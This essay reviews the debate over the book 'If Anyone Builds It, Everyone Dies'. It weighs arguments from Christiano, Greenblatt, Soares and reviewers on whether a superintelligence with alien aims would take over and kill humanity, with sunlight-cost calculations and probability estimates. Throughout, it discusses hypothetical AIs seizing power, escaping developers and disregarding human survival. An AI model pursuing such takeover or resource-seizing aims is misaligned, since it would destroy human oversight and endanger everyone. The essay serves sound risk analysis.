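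Harms has the stronger argument on the second premise, because the speed of progress does not decide whether training produces alien aims. Speed does affect whether developers would notice such aims in time to have a chance of correcting them. Collier's criticism stands on that point, because the book claims that every attempt to correct them will fail. In the comment, Collier says she would agree with a book that claimed "an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

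Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that developers gradually made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. This is a good reason to doubt that failure is certain, but it is weaker evidence about an AI's aims, because an early version of Mink would look controllable too.

### Reviewers who doubted only the certainty

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky and Soares do "a remarkably good job" of explaining how an AI's aims could end up far from its developers', though he wonders whether this is the step that most people doubt. His main complaint is about the story of Sable, which depends on a new technique that makes the AI much cleverer when it runs on more chips at once. Alexander calls this a deus ex machina. He had worked with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AIs become dangerous more gradually, and found that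 story easier to believe. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares really do imagine a single AI that becomes dangerous too fast for anyone to notice, and after arguing with them about it, he still does not understand why they do.

He opens his *Book Review* by saying that most people in AI safety, himself included, see "some chance, 5 or 15 or 30 percent" that AI might turn against humanity catastrophically. He puts MIRI's figure at around 95 to 99 percent. The lower numbers describe the range of opinion among people he considers moderate, not a calculation. He later gives his own figure as below 25 percent.

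Much of Alexander's caution comes from how people responded to other feared disasters. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and experts who played down COVID left countries unprepared. He concludes that people need practical wisdom to tell which warnings to act on. He thinks AI deserves more concern than most, but these arguments give no reason to expect an AI to care about humans.

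Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review*, agrees with the book's central claim but would add "probably" before "dies". In the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), Shariatmadari contrasts disasters that people wrongly ignored with predicted ones that never came, such as Malthus's population collapse and the Y2K bug. He notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Yudkowsky's failed prediction is a good reason to distrust his 99.5 percent estimate, but it has no bearing on what training does to an AI's aims.

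## Whether an AI that does not care about humans would kill them

The third premise of the indifference argument is that an AI pursuing alien aims would destroy what humans need to survive, or would have a reason to remove them. Few reviewers disputed this for an AI that does not care about people at all. The harder case is an AI that cares very slightly, because a superintelligence could keep people alive while giving up almost nothing.

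In The Argument, Kelsey Piper doubted other parts of the book but was convinced that most of what a superintelligence might do would kill everyone as a side effect. Piper also accepted the book's comparison with other species, in which humanity could kill every tiger or chimpanzee and has to work quite hard not to do so by accident.

In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends the claim that an indifferent AI would kill humans. Gary Marcus had summarised the book as claiming that any AI smarter than humans will "inevitably seek to eliminate all humans", and had pointed out that existing AIs show no malice. Mowshowitz replies that indifference would be enough for an AI to kill humans, and so would "a more important priority", since people often destroy things they like when those things are in the way. He argues that the best way to achieve almost any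 goal would not involve humans, and that past AIs were too weak to find such solutions.

Other critics questioned different parts of the argument. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) lists three things the book fails to settle: how hard it is to give a superintelligence the aims its developers intend, whether an AI with the wrong aims would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. Kraus doubts that a superintelligence would want to disempower humanity, because engineers can pause training, test a model and change it, which nobody could do with evolution. This objection is about where the AI's aims come from, so it belongs to the second premise. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whose review Mowshowitz summarises, objected mainly that the world may change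 a lot before superintelligence arrives.

Their silence on the third premise is only weak evidence that it is sound. Both had larger disagreements with the book to write about.

### Monkeys and horses

Two reviewers criticized the step from indifference to killing. Ball complained in the Spectator that the book skips it, and Transformer's reviewer was not convinced that an AI with different goals must exterminate humans.

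Transformer's *Book Review* uses one of the book's recurring comparisons to argue against it. Humans have overwhelming power over monkeys and might satisfy their own aims better by eliminating them, yet monkeys still exist.

A reader replied in a comment under the review that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species as a side effect. The reader wrote that, despite the efforts of a few conservationists, people have valued lumber and farmland more than the monkeys that lived there.

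This is a good answer to the idea that the powerful leave the weak alone, but it doesn't fully explain why there are monkeys left. They survive partly because humans have not yet been able, or needed, to use every forest, and partly because some people care about monkeys and protect them. Neither reason would help humans against a completely indifferent superintelligence, because it could use everything and would not care to protect them. But if the AI cared about humans even slightly, the second reason would matter a great deal.

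The same reader linked to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page in the book's online supplement that deals with a similar objection. After cars arrived, the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a proportional fall in the human population would be the worst event in history. Horses also remained useful for some farm work and for sport, advantages that people might lack. If someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride, even fewer real ones would have survived.

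Soares had made a similar point about cows in *But why would the AI kill us?*, his 2023 post on the indifference argument. He argued that people keep cows partly because they can't yet take them apart and reassemble them into something more useful. He expected the number of cows to collapse too if laboratories learned to grow meat.

The authors answer that the remaining horses survive because people like them, and conclude that human survival "all comes down to whether the AIs care about us". In doing so, they concede an important point to Transformer's reviewer, that different goals alone do not guarantee extermination, because an AI could have very strange goals and still have some fondness for people. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the second, that the AI's aims would give human welfare no weight.

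The book's reply about trade is among the stronger of its replies to the five hopes. In an earlier essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky explains how trade works with two imaginary countries. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both countries gain, even though Freedonia is better at making both foods.

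That arithmetic compares trading with not trading and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia could take Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas, where the land could be worth more to the newcomers than anything its inhabitants had to sell. Similarly, a superintelligence would trade with people only if they could produce more with their sunlight than it could with the same sunlight.

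Collier reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but disagree more about whether this would lead to extinction. Much of that disagreement is about the hope that the AI would leave people alone, and about how few resources that would take.

### What it would cost to leave people alone

Some people argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky responds by calculating part of what the AI would give up by sparing Earth. If the AI surrounded the sun with energy collectors, it would have to leave a gap to keep Earth alive, and it would lose the light that passed through.

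Seen from the sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *R* of about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere with a radius *d* of about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare that light to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect the money. Yudkowsky says the outcome depends almost entirely on whether Arnault wants to spend $77 that way.

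Suppose the AI values having all the resources at 1, loses a share *c* of that value by sparing humans, and values their survival at *w* on the same scale. It gets 1 if it takes everything and 1 − *c* + *w* if it spares humans, so it does better by sparing them whenever *w* is greater than *c*.

An AI with *w* = 0 would not give up the sunlight, however small the amount. It would leave the gap if *w* were one billionth, which is more than twice the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light it would lose, but not if *w* were one ten-billionth. This assumes that twice the resources are worth twice as much to the AI. If each additional unit were worth less to it than the last, it would lose even less by sparing people.

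Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system would not protect people from an AI that gives them zero weight. But the same calculation shows that the AI would only have to care about people a little to keep them alive. As he notes, a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's bodies going. This is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food and keeping people warm would take more.

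Burning the biosphere for fuel would yield very little energy compared with collecting the sun's whole output. In his 2023 post, Soares estimated from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. An AI that already collected all of the sun's output would gather the equivalent of ten days of Earth's sunlight in less than a thousandth of a second. An indifferent AI would still burn the biosphere, but one with even a slight preference for leaving people alive might not.

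The calculation also assumes that the AI would want all the sunlight. Most people do not need to conquer the Earth to achieve their aims, and an AI might likewise be satisfied with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky answers that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another one. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer, and he argues that training an AI on ever harder problems makes it more persistent.

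He adds that a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor, since that could be the easiest way to get things done. An AI with a hundred separate wants would also probably have at least one that it could always satisfy a little better with more energy.

The practical answer is persuasive as long as developers keep building new AIs. One easily satisfied superintelligence would not protect anyone from the next, unless it cared enough to stop people from building another. The claim about a hundred wants is more speculative. It also supports the opposing view, because if an AI is likely to have at least one want that can never be fully satisfied, it may also have at least one that is about people.

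### Whether caring a little would be enough

The most detailed argument about this took place two years before the book, in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance at "more like a 50% than a 99%". He complained that Soares had given no figures, and guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources.

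Most of that would come from saving time. An AI that industrialised as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and Christiano thought this danger was more important and easier to believe than a sphere around the sun. Keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI by about a month. He thought the delay would be only hours or days on MIRI's view of how fast events would move. Either delay would be tiny for an AI that planned to spread across galaxies over billions of years.

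Christiano then argued that a very small preference about humans would outweigh such a small gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more on preserving nature or on respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. He wrote that AIs' preferences will probably be messy too, and that an AI could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. He also thought an AI might spare people in the hope of a reward from other powerful beings, such as aliens who cared about humans.

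Christiano still expected many deaths, but he doubted the book's main explanation for them. He thought humans were most likely to die because several AIs were fighting each other. Moving a few days faster would gain little for AIs as a whole, but it could decide which of them won. A relatively weak AI might also kill many people because it had no easier way to protect itself from them. Or an AI might have some particular use for Earth, be impatient, or not like humans very much. He considered each of these more likely than an AI that "literally doesn't care at all" and kills people for their resources.

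Soares replied that he had meant only to show what a completely indifferent AI would do, and he added a line to the top of the post to make this clear. He agreed that this did not by itself show that everyone would probably die. That conclusion also requires that the AI not care about humans, a claim he said he had argued for elsewhere. He did not expect long fights between AIs, because he thought one AI would probably gain a decisive advantage.

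Soares also conceded that an AI was "moderately likely" to care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expected it to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he counted as killing the originals. He was not highly confident that people would get no future at all, and said they might end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He thought this possibility mattered much less than losing the rest of the universe.

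Another commenter objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter wrote that if near-certain death is an exaggeration, claiming it is as wrong as climate activists saying that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anyone, saying that every plausible future he had considered included something he would call death. The objection is more serious for the book than for the post about what an indifferent AI would do, because the book says that everyone will die.

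MIRI replies in the book's online supplement that AIs won't care "in the way that matters". It considers an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". By the calculation above, that is more than enough to leave Earth its sunlight. MIRI doubts that this would turn out well, because the AI's other preferences would distort this one. People who love nature might still want to get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them. It might also grant everyone's wishes until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or count all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

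A commenter replying to Christiano under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, makes the same point about kindness. The commenter might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but would rather spend the same $5 satisfying them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship, if that were possible.

These examples are good reasons not to rely on a small amount of kindness from an AI, but not all of them support the book's title. In some, everyone dies or becomes unrecognisable. In others, people survive in a terrible future, for instance one where an AI holds them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

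Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to quantify the possibilities in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he connected to the debate about the book. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die. But he estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI that cared only slightly about people might still keep them in a shelter and boil the oceans.

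Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, perhaps because the AIs were racing each other, were impatient, or never got round to such a low priority. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that wanted to do something lethal to people, he puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at around 25 percent. Industrial expansion, the book's side-effect killing, accounts for about 15 of those 25 points. He expects about half of all people to die on average.

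Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and the figures are guesses, but they show where he differs from the book. His definition of survival is no more generous than Soares's, because he also counts it as death if an AI changes people into very different people without their consent. His main disagreement with the book is that he expects AIs to have some reason to keep people alive.

A commenter beneath Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of his argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, mostly because of possible future dealings with aliens. The commenter put the chance that an AI would learn in training to value humans for their own sake at only about 1 percent, because so many things would have to go right. If developers could manage that, the commenter argued, the AI probably wouldn't take over at all.

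This assumes that an AI will care about people only if its developers succeed in making it care. Christiano argues that an AI could also come to care by accident, as one preference among many, which seems more plausible for an AI that learns from an enormous amount of writing by and about humans. But an accidental preference about humans might not be kind. Greenblatt allows that training could leave an AI wanting to do something to people that would amount to killing them, though he thinks this is unlikely. Sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that a slight preference either way could decide what happened to everyone, and nobody can yet predict from an AI's training which preference it would have.
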